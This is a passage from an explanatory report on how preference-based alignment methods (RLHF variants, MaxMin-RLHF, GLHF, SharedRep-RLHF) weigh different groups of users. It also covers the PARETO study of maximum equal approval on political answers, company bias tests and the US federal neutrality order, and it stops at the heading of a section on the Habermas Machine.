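That case depends on annotators seeing very different answers from those the model tends to give. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, has since shown that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. When the comparisons come from the same distribution as the original model's answers, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has distortion within a constant factor of the optimum. With a mismatch, its distortion in a representative case grows roughly as β times B, where B limits how far the two distributions differ on a logarithmic scale. A plain-language summary of the paper calls the loss "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers therefore face less risk than the 2025 bounds suggested. The factor of about β/2 remains,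 because it comes from the comparisons themselves. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise holds that nobody can learn average reward from anonymous comparisons, and extends the criticism to direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't train a separate reward model.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, pooled training gives users less weight the more predictable their choices are, so the people who care most count least. In the paper's example, 70% of users slightly prefer an option and 30% strongly oppose it. If the option is worth 1 to the first group and −10 to the second, its average value is −2.3, but it wins 51% of comparisons, so pooled training favors it. Pooled training would still favor it if the 30% disliked it a hundred times more.

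Their remedy changes only the formula that scores the reward model's errors. The standard formula trains the model to match the percentage of users who chose each answer, while theirs trains it to predict only which answer more users chose. They prove that this recovers the correct order of average utilities if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that every unusually strong liking is matched by an equally strong dislike. In a simulation with digital stand-ins for real users, the change reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But the symmetry condition fails in the 70/30 example, where the new formula also picks the option that wins 51% of comparisons.

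### Guarantees for every group

A policy that does well for the average user can still fail particular groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* extends the guarantee to groups that developers name in advance, including overlapping ones. The guarantee measures each group's utility against what the group would get from its own best fixed policy. The paper's algorithm, GLHF, approaches the same bound D(β) for all the groups at once as the number of preference comparisons grows.

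GLHF keeps a separate policy and a weight for each group. A young parent who works from home gets a weighted mixture of the policies for young people, parents and home workers. Each comparison this person makes updates all three, so the developers don't have to divide the data among every combination of groups. Adding more groups requires few extra comparisons, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Small groups need larger samples, because the error depends on how many sampled users belong to the group. A group with 1% of the population needs a total sample about ten times as large as a group with 10%.

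The researchers tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, sorted into six overlapping groups. They turned each person's ratings into a single comparison for training and measured the results on other people's ratings. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under NLHF, so it got about 93% and 78% of the utility of its own best fixed policy. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so NLHF left the worst-served group further from its benchmark than random service did, even though it raised the average for the whole population. In a second test, an AI model playing 16 personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and the corresponding distortions were 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for random answers.

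GLHF gets these results by giving different people different answers, which isn't possible when everyone has to read the same text or the developer can't tell which groups a user belongs to.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

MaxMin-RLHF trains one policy for everyone to raise the reward of the group that is currently worst off. Preference data often don't identify the groups, so Chakraborty and colleagues first infer them using expectation-maximization. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with a different reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the model that gives the highest probability to that person's recorded choices, then refits each model using only its annotators' comparisons. It repeats both steps until the groups stabilize.

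The algorithm next trains a policy π to achieve

max over π of min over u of [average reward of π under group u's model − penalty for drifting from the original model].

In each round, MaxMin-RLHF calculates the reward for every group and updates the policy to raise the lowest one, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. If another group then becomes the worst off, the next update raises that group's reward instead.

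MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's satisfaction over all prompts before identifying the least satisfied group. A religious minority could get poor answers about religion but excellent ones about cooking and programming, and its average might never be the lowest. The method therefore protects a group's overall experience, which is a weaker guarantee than applying maximin to each answer. A developer concerned about a sensitive subject would have to run the calculation on prompts about that subject.

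### The experiments

The smaller experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to write movie reviews. The majority (80%) preferred positive reviews and the minority (20%) preferred short ones. Both sets of preferences were generated automatically, the majority's with a sentiment classifier and the minority's from text length. Pooled training produced reviews that were very positive but longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

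In this test, a short positive review suited both groups, because the majority didn't care much about length and the minority didn't care about tone. The experiment shows that pooled training can neglect a minority even when serving it would barely hurt the majority. It doesn't test what happens when one group can gain only if another loses.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups, labeled P1, P2 and P3. GPT-4 again simulated the annotators. Each training set contained 60 simulated users, 30 from each group, and the clustering assigned all of them to the correct group after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged, by each group's preferences, whether the trained model's answers to 50 test prompts were better than those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the trained model's percentage of wins. In the pooled runs at 10:1, group A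 is the majority.

| Training method | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, groups at 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, groups at 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of 10:1, pooled training produced answers that, for the minority, lost to the original model's more often than they won. The majority was no better off than at 1:1.

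Comparing MaxMin-RLHF with pooled training at 10:1 favors MaxMin-RLHF, because its reward models were trained on an even mixture of users. The fairer comparison is with pooled training at 1:1, where MaxMin-RLHF is ahead in all six columns, but by 3 points or less in five of them. If each percentage is based on about 50 judgments, its standard error is around 7 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Simulated annotators also make clustering unusually easy. A language model that follows a written description of its tastes is likely to be more consistent than a person, and real people don't fall into two sharply separate types.

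### What the impossibility theorem shows

Chakraborty and colleagues present MaxMin-RLHF as a response to what they call an impossibility result. They define the alignment gap for a group as the score of the policy that would be ideal for that group minus the score of the policy it actually gets, both measured by the group's own reward model. Their theorem says that under pooled training, this gap is at least

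C × ε × (1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and C depends on technical properties of the model and the training. If there are only two groups, ε is the same for both. A group with 10% of the feedback then has a minimum gap nine times that of a group with 90%. The theorem doesn't imply that the gap is large, since C may be small.

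MaxMin-RLHF can't remove this gap in general. With the usual penalty for drifting, each group has exactly one ideal policy, so a single policy can't match both groups' ideals if they differ. Suppose 80% of users get a reward of 1 from answer P and 0 from Q, the other 20% get the reverse, and the penalty is negligible. Pooled training gives P nearly always, so the gaps are 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF gives each answer half the time, so both gaps are 0.5. The gaps add up to 1 either way, but the average user's reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5 under MaxMin-RLHF.

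In the movie review test, by contrast, MaxMin-RLHF narrowed the minority's gap with little loss to the majority, because the pooled policy was inefficient. The method can remove that kind of inefficiency, but where the groups conflict, it shifts the loss from one group to another. Harsanyi, Rawls and Scanlon disagreed about whether the loss should be shifted, and the theorem has no bearing on that question.

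The remedy also doesn't match the theorem. The alignment gap is a form of regret, since it compares what a group gets with what it could have had. MaxMin-RLHF instead raises the lowest reward, so it can keep training for a group that has no gap left. Minimax regret would be the natural response to the theorem.

Using regret would also avoid a measurement problem. Bradley–Terry data determine only the differences between a group's scores, which are all that regret depends on. A developer can't tell from comparisons alone which group has the lowest reward, so using maximin requires choosing a zero point for each group.

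### Finding the groups

MaxMin-RLHF protects only the groups that its clustering finds. If the developer chooses two clusters for a population with five kinds of people, at least four kinds must share a reward model with another. The clusters may also reflect an unimportant difference, such as a taste for long answers, rather than a moral or religious one. Because the algorithm assigns each annotator to one cluster, it can't represent someone who agrees with one group on style and another on politics.

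Clustering also needs several comparisons from each person. Suppose one reward model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 70% and another gives each 30%. After ten comparisons, the annotator's choices are almost 5,000 times more likely under the first model than under the second. After one comparison, the ratio is only 7 to 3. Gölz and colleagues see "no hope to cluster users" when people are unlabeled and may provide just one comparison each. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports a similar difficulty for DPO with hidden groups, and cites work by Chidambaram and colleagues that asks for richer feedback than a choice between two answers. Developers could instead ask annotators which groups they belong to. GLHF requires this information, but the developer must still decide which groups to name.

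### Small groups

The theorem implies that pooled training is riskiest for the smallest groups. MaxMin-RLHF also serves these groups least reliably, because it has few of their comparisons to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the movie review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the minority's scores fell steadily as its share shrank. MaxMin-RLHF brought the two groups close to parity only when the minority's share reached about 20%, the exact share used in the original experiment.

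Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the maximin objective but changes how the reward models learn. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate model to each group. SharedRep-RLHF first uses everyone's comparisons to learn which traits people value in answers, such as brevity or correctness, and then learns how much weight each group gives each trait. With 10,000 comparisons and a minority of 1%, a separate model for the minority would be trained on only 100 comparisons. The error bound in the researchers' analysis shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so using all 10,000 makes it about ten times smaller.

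In a new version of the movie review test, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short. When the minority was 1%, its average score was 0.687 under SharedRep-RLHF and 0.590 under MaxMin-RLHF. Training on the groups' true scores, which no developer would have, reached 0.808. SharedRep-RLHF did better with a 1% minority than MaxMin-RLHF did with a 20% minority (0.673).

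A test on school mathematics problems had mixed results. Both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brief solutions and the minority detailed, step-by-step ones. With a minority of 5%, SharedRep-RLHF scored 0.288 for the minority and MaxMin-RLHF scored 0.137. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher with a minority of 15% (0.317 to 0.277) and 20% (0.296 to 0.270). One plausible explanation is that sharing helps when a group has too little data but hurts when it has enough. Both tests also included a preference shared by the two groups, which favors SharedRep-RLHF. A minority whose values have little in common with the majority's would benefit less from the method.

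Even with better reward models, training still has to identify which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues give the first estimate of how many comparisons this takes; the original work on MaxMin-RLHF offered no performance guarantee. The number that is enough grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the next candidate. Halving Δ multiplies this number by 16. When two groups are almost equally badly off, confusing them does little harm at first, but if training keeps choosing the wrong one, it will neglect the other.

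### Large losses for many people

The MaxMin-RLHF objective does not depend on group size. If the groups in the example with P and Q made up 99% and 1% of users, MaxMin-RLHF would still give each answer half the time, and the average reward would fall from 0.99 to 0.5. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine different preferences after training that needs less computation, points out that maximin is equivalent to maximizing a weighted average of the groups' rewards when an opponent chooses the weights to make the policy's score as low as possible. In this example, the two groups end up with equal weight, so each member of the small group counts 99 times as much as each member of the large one. Choosing between maximin and the ordinary average is therefore a choice of weights, and there are many possibilities between them.

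Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose a more direct way to limit harm: maximize total welfare, but forbid policies that harm any individual or group by more than a set amount. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of an answer, and they define a model's impact as its average effect on those features once people are using it. A person's welfare is then the sum of the impact on each feature multiplied by that person's weight for it, so a limit on harm is a linear constraint. Finding the best model within such limits is a standard optimization problem, and maximin is the special case that protects the worst-off person as strongly as possible.

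The three answers X, Y and Z show how such a limit works. Group C's approval of them was 0.10, 0.30 and 0.35, and their average approval across groups was 0.705, 0.655 and 0.405. A rule that maximizes the average but requires every group's approval to be at least 0.25 rejects X and picks Y. Raising the minimum to 0.35 makes the rule pick Z, the maximin answer, and lowering it to 0.10 makes it pick X. If the system can vary its answers and the minimum applies to a group's average approval, small changes in the minimum produce small changes in the outcome. For example, the system can meet a minimum of 0.25 by giving X a quarter of the time and Y otherwise, for an average of about 0.668.

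This is close to the mixed rule that people favored in the experiments by Frohlich and colleagues. It resolves the objection about large losses only if the minimum is reasonable, and the mathematics doesn't determine what a reasonable minimum is. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare relative to a model that chooses between answers at random. This provides the zero point that MaxMin-RLHF lacks, but a group can be better off than under random choice and still dislike most of the answers it gets. They also consider a rule that lets a person lose more when the public gains more. Under that rule, group C could lose a lot if enough other users benefited. Their tests use real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. In the first two, a poor outcome can leave someone without a transplant or a meal, so a strict minimum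 is much easier to justify there than for approval of a chatbot's answer.

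## Maximum equal approval: a test of AI answers on twenty American disputes

Developers have a strong reason to give everyone the same answer to a political question, but people disagree sharply about what that answer should be. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at UC Berkeley, proposed a standard he called maximum equal approval. Under this standard, an AI system should answer a controversial question in the way that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on every side. In May 2026, Stray and colleagues published a test of the standard with 7,434 Americans.

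### From Wikipedia's policy to a formula

Stray first rejected two simpler definitions of neutrality. The first, that an AI system should never change anyone's political opinions, would require a model to hide good arguments, or lie, whenever the facts might change someone's mind. Some concern about influence is still reasonable. In an early 2024 experiment that Stray describes, conversations with several language models shifted people's voting intentions toward Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, though nobody had told the models to persuade. The second definition is objectivity, in the sense of reporting only facts. But writers can report only facts and still mislead people by leaving others out, and someone has to decide which facts matter.

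Stray found a better model in Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Wikipedia's editors try to write articles that all the major participants in a dispute would accept as an accurate and complete account of their own views. The participants don't have to agree with each other. Stray turned this into a survey question: does the answer fairly represent your view, among others? Developers could ask people on each side, or train a model to predict their answers, much as a reward model predicts preferences.

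The 2026 study gives a formal version. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y, either as a percentage or as an average rating. The maximum equal approval answer is

y* = the answer y on the Pareto frontier that minimizes f(s₁(y), s₂(y)),

where f measures imbalance. The researchers consider three measures: the difference |s₁ − s₂|, the ratio |log(s₁/s₂)|, and −min(s₁, s₂). Minimizing the third is the same as applying maximin to the two scores.

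All three select the same answer if the frontier includes one that both sides approve of equally. If both sides rate that answer at 0.68, the difference and the log ratio are zero, the lowest possible value. Any other answer on the frontier must score above 0.68 with one side and below 0.68 with the other. Otherwise, one of the two answers would be at least as good for both sides and better for one, and the worse answer would not be on the frontier. The equal answer therefore also maximizes the lower of the two sides' scores. Such an answer exists if the frontier is continuous and includes answers that favor each side. Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to be roughly continuous because a writer can vary a text in many small ways, each of which might shift approval slightly.

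When there are only a few candidate answers, none may get equal approval from both sides, and the measures can disagree. Suppose one answer scores 0.55 with the first side and 0.80 with the second, while the only alternative scores 0.70 and 0.50. The alternative has the smaller difference (0.20 against 0.25) and the smaller ratio (1.40 against 1.45). But the first answer has the higher minimum, and its average is also higher if the sides are equally large. Maximin seems the better measure in such cases, because a smaller gap doesn't benefit the side that approves less.

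### The PARETO study

The researchers chose 20 policy issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control, deportation, school vouchers and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue, they searched past surveys for a standard question that captured the main disagreement. They used participants' answers to that question to assign them to a side.

The researchers then collected ten prompts per issue from Reddit, two at each of five levels from "strongly for" to "strongly against", and edited them lightly. They had to write one neutral prompt about school vouchers themselves. Some prompts are plain, such as "What are your opinions on gun control?", while others are charged, such as one in which a user asks whether immigration agents can arrest a Spanish-speaking neighbor who slammed a door.

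Each of the 200 prompts had eight answers of about 150 words, 1,600 answers in all. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one arguing for each side and one balanced. For the balanced answer, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the two one-sided answers and told it to write a short opening, equal-length paragraphs for the two sides, and a neutral closing about the tradeoffs. They varied which side came first.

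Each participant gave a position on four randomly chosen issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", "This AI response is fair" and "This AI response includes my view". The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings.

The study uses approval as its main measure instead of the question about inclusion that Stray proposed in 2025. Ratings on the seven statements were correlated, and the balanced answer averaged above 0.60 with both sides on every one. A group average of 0.68 means the average rating was slightly below "agree", which counts as 0.75, not that 68% of the group approved.

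### What people approved of

On every issue, at least one type of answer had average approval above 0.60 from both sides. For hate speech and school vouchers, the best type reached about 0.70 with both. The table shows each type's average approval across the 20 issues. The last two columns show the number of issues on which each type was on the Pareto frontier of the eight types, and the number on which it had the smallest approval gap between the sides of any answer on the frontier.

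| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
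| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |

The balanced answer lowered each side's approval by only 0.06 compared with an argument for its own view, and raised it by 0.21 compared with an argument for the opposing view. Equal paragraphs did not guarantee equal approval, since one side might have distrusted AI more or found its own paragraph less convincing. The choice of imbalance measure hardly changed the results. The ratio gave the same counts as the difference, and maximin added one issue to Claude's count and removed one from Gemini's.

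On six of the 20 issues, the liberal side gave another type of answer a higher average rating than the argument for its own side. In five of those six, its top-rated answer was a model's default.

Four of the five default answers scored higher with liberals than with conservatives, and GPT-5.4's had the largest gap. Claude's default came closest to the balanced answer. If the two sides were equally large, Claude's default would average 0.67 and the balanced answer 0.685, with the whole difference due to lower scores from conservatives.

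Grok's default had almost no average lean because its leans on individual issues nearly cancelled out. It leaned toward liberals on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and toward conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. A developer who looked only at the average would miss these leans. Both sides rated Grok's default so low that it was on the frontier for only one issue. The other models' leans also varied by issue. On school vouchers and hate speech, most defaults scored higher with conservatives.

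Charged prompts led to significantly lower approval than neutral ones, especially for the default answers.

Balanced answers lost much more approval on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the argument on their side. On shifting police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who disapprove of including the other side at all. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

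Stray's original question would have asked this person only whether the answer fairly represented their view, among others. A question about approval lets people mark an answer down for including their opponents' view. Asking about fairness might not solve this problem, because participants rated an argument for their own side as at least as fair, on average, as the balanced answer, with a difference of 2% or less. A high fairness rating from one side is therefore weak evidence that an answer is fair, and high ratings from both sides are better evidence.

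### When the targets conflict

The balanced answer ranks above the two one-sided ones under both maximin and minimax regret, regardless of each side's size. Its lowest score is 0.68, and neither side's regret exceeds 0.06, while a one-sided answer leaves the opposing side with a regret of 0.27.

Average approval depends on the sizes. If conservatives are a share p of users, the conservative argument has a higher average than the balanced answer when

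0.74p + 0.48(1 − p) > 0.68p + 0.69(1 − p).

This simplifies to 0.06p > 0.21(1 − p), so p must exceed 0.21/0.27, or about 78%. The threshold is the same for the liberal argument. The researchers chose issues on which Americans are closely divided, so the average would usually favor balance as well for a system that serves the whole country. A developer whose users mostly belong to one party could face a conflict between the targets.

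The conflict can begin sooner if the alternative is a default answer with a moderate lean. GPT-5.4's default gains 0.03 with liberals over the balanced answer and loses 0.08 with conservatives, so it has the higher average once liberals exceed about 73% of users. The liberal argument overtakes it only above 81%. These thresholds are approximate because they rest on small differences between rounded scores, but they suggest that a developer who maximizes average approval among mostly liberal users might end up with a mild lean that is hard to notice.

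On abortion, the threshold could be much lower. If the 26% loss means 0.26 on the approval scale, and the conservative argument lowers liberals' approval by the usual 0.21, the conservative argument has the higher average approval once conservatives exceed 45% of users, so it could win even though most users opposed it. If it lowers liberals' approval by more than 0.21, the threshold would be higher.

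Majority choice would favor balanced answers the least. If all users ranked the answers in the same order as their side does on average, the one-sided argument would beat the balanced answer once its side made up more than half of users. The study can't show how often this would happen, because each participant saw only one answer per issue.

### Limits of the evidence

All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research. The method could work with other countries' disputes and more than two sides, but these results don't show how much approval would be possible in those cases. In 2025, Stray had suggested that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza was a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side.

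The study is better at comparing types of answers than individual texts. Its 29,736 readings were spread over 1,600 answers, so only about 19 people rated each one, roughly nine per side. The scores above 0.60 that it found on both sides of every issue are therefore averages over ten prompts, not ratings of a single text.

Participants also judged answers to questions they hadn't asked themselves. A person who has just asked an angry question about immigration may be less patient with a balanced reply than someone reading it in a survey. The researchers told GPT-5.4 what the two sides were when it wrote the balanced answers. In ordinary use, an AI system would have to recognize that a question was controversial and work out who disagreed about what.

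The researchers also did not measure accuracy. They instructed the model to state arguments "directly as facts" in the one-sided answers, and people on the matching side gave those answers the highest average approval. Even disputes about values involve factual questions, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and an approval score does not show whether an answer got them right.

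Like maximin, equal approval gives each member of a small side more influence than each member of a large one. Stray and colleagues defend this partly because minorities often have less power and partly because they want people on all sides to keep using the same trusted source. They also consider the opposite criticism, that treating a weak group and a strong one equally preserves the imbalance between them. They reply that equal weighting is a reasonable starting point because people often disagree about which side has more power, but they accept that other weights may sometimes be better.

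Small groups benefit from equal weight only if they count as a side, and an answer that represented every position would be too long to read. The researchers suggest a method that chooses k positions to represent a population of n people and guarantees proportional representation to any sufficiently like-minded group of at least n/k people. With five positions, a group would need 20% of the population to qualify. Stray thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit when developers test answers. A religious minority of 2% could therefore have no guaranteed place, while a group just above the cutoff would count as much as the largest.

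### False balance

An answer can mislead people by presenting two sides as equally credible when the evidence strongly favors one. Few participants raised this objection. They gave very low ratings to only 4% of balanced answers, and they complained of false balance in about a tenth of their comments on those low-rated answers. But the researchers had deliberately chosen disputes about values, asking about carbon taxes, for example, instead of whether the climate is changing. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the rule would work in a factual dispute.

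In 2025, Stray considered the hardest kind of case, using the shape of the earth as an example. Including the case for a flat earth would waste most users' time. But if the user believes the earth is flat, Stray thinks the answer should include the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the user will find the arguments for a round earth more convincing. If a major policy depended on the question, perhaps everyone should see both sets of arguments.

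The 2026 study makes three replies to the objection. Most real controversies involve disagreement about values, and many apparent disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust. People will also object to misleading arguments from the other side, which should make the chosen answer more accurate. Finally, once a dangerous belief is common enough to be a recognizable controversy, suppressing it is likely to do more harm than good, because groups shut out of democratic debate tend to turn against democracy. The researchers make an exception for cases such as imminent incitement to violence. They leave the effect on accuracy to future research.

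The second reply matters most for factual questions, and it is doubtful. People can object to accurate statements as easily as to misleading ones. Suppose an accurate answer about vaccines and autism scores 0.85 with most people and 0.20 with those who believe in a link, while a vague answer scores 0.50 with both. If these are the only candidates, maximum equal approval selects the vague answer. A better-written accurate answer might win over some believers, but the formula does not take the evidence into account.

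A developer could instead require accuracy first and apply maximum equal approval only to the answers that pass. On a carbon tax, for example, every answer would have to describe the climate evidence correctly, and the developer would then use the two sides' approval to choose how to present the arguments about cost and responsibility. This would prevent the worst cases of false balance. But someone would have to decide which facts are settled, and some users would dispute those decisions too.

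### How AI companies measure political bias

Companies mostly measure political bias by having one AI model grade another's answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make requests from opposing political positions, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A Claude model checks whether the tested model helped equally well with both. It also records how often the tested model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

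Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with the Claude grader on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Agreement between AI graders doesn't show that they share the public's idea of fairness. Llama's score also depended on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one of the answers was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

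A model can pass this even-handedness test without producing any broadly acceptable answers. If it wrote equally persuasive essays for and against gun control, it would score high, although each essay might please only one side. That is reasonable when users ask for an essay, but the test doesn't measure maximum equal approval, which applies to a single answer that people on both sides read.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests individual answers for bias. It uses roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. An AI grader penalizes answers that dismiss the user's view, amplify the user's slant, present political opinions as the model's own, cover one side selectively, or refuse without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o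 scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Charged prompts produced more bias, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Since most conversations have nothing to do with politics, this figure is of little use for judging bias in the political ones.

In the later test, GPT-5.4's default answers scored 0.12 lower with conservatives than with liberals. This does not contradict OpenAI's findings about GPT-5. The models differ, and OpenAI's grader checks for particular faults, so an answer can avoid all of them and still appeal more to one side.

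Stray and colleagues criticize the tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for being proprietary, covering only the American left–right divide, and lacking human ratings of the answers. The first criticism is unfair to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. The other two are stronger. In the PARETO data, most participants took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative position on others, and opinions on labor unions and the death penalty did not match the left–right divide well.

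The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors instead asked people directly about slant. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as leaning left, and a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral and more trusted. But perceived slant is also an incomplete measure, because a refusal may favor neither party and still satisfy nobody.

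The companies' written principles are closer to maximum equal approval than their tests are. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognize and support. It also wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, to use neutral terms where possible, and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Customers who build products on Claude can choose other values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

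OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quoted an early 2025 version, which called for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) reports an August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for political questions because charged prompts often contain disputed premises.

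Both companies put limits on balance that maximum equal approval lacks. Anthropic's limit depends on whether there is a consensus, and the one in the quoted OpenAI text depends on how reliable the sources are. Stray's rule counts a position as a side if enough people hold it, so a popular belief with no reliable source behind it could qualify under that rule but not under OpenAI's wording. The companies' limits guard better against false balance, but they also give the companies more power to decide which views deserve a hearing.

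### The federal standard

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

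The order applies only to federal purchases. Vendors can meet its requirement to disclose ideological judgments by publishing documents such as the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor fails to comply, the vendor must pay for removing the system.

The Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to carry this out in its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. They must request basic documents from vendors, including a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and risks. They may also request the results of bias tests, such as tests using pairs of prompts on political topics, but the memo sets no passing score.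 The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. Guidance from the Department of Energy (2026) confirms that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models.

This standard mainly covers what developers do and disclose, whereas maximum equal approval concerns how people on each side receive an answer. A model that leans left because of its training data, without anyone intending it, would not clearly violate the ban on intentionally encoded judgments. A developer who deliberately built in a political view could comply with that ban by making the view visible to users. Either model could score far from equal approval.

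The order also takes a position on one of the disputes in the PARETO study, workplace DEI programs. It calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, so an answer that followed its description closely would probably not win equal approval from both sides.

### Whether an answer can be neutral at all

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no standard can remove every political preference. They define neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, but argue that a commitment to neutrality already favors values such as tolerance and civility. Moderate views are also political positions, so the middle of the political spectrum isn't neutral. Silence can help the stronger side. People can't check for neutrality with certainty, because they can't fully know a developer's intentions or predict an answer's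 consequences.

They also give two technical reasons. People select the training data and rate the answers, and their biases can enter the model at both stages. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so one that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer in a particular conversation.

They conclude that developers should aim for approximations, each of which has drawbacks. Refusing to answer avoids taking a position but may keep people from learning things such as what their rights are. Giving related facts instead of a direct answer can suggest something unintended. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take that as an endorsement of 30%. Presenting all reasonable views gives people more information, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and the answer may become long or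 create false balance. Labeling an answer as biased is honest but leaves the bias in place. Developers can also adapt a system to each user's politics, or rely on a variety of systems with different leanings.

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same research, reports a test of ten models in which open-source models showed more political bias overall and engaged more readily with harmful content.

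Maximum equal approval avoids part of this argument because people on each side can report whether they approve. It doesn't require a neutral point between left and right, or knowledge of the developer's intentions. It also doesn't require a moderate position. The balanced answers in the PARETO study presented two opposing arguments without proposing a compromise policy, and the study did not separately test answers that argued for one.

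The rest of the argument still applies, because a developer has to choose the sides, the survey question and the weight of each group. Stray's proposal also rests on the moral commitment that people with opposing views deserve equal respect, even if their views are not equally good. Someone who thinks one side should have no place in the debate would reject that commitment and have little reason to regard the resulting answer as neutral.

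## The Habermas Machine: an AI mediator that writes group statements

A developer who writes one answer for a whole country has to decide in advance which sides exist and how much each should count. In a small group, the members can state their own views, read a proposed text and vote on it. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that uses this process to write group statements, texts meant to express what the members of a disagreeing group can jointly endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of democracy centers on free and equal public argument.

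### The 2022 system and its welfare functions

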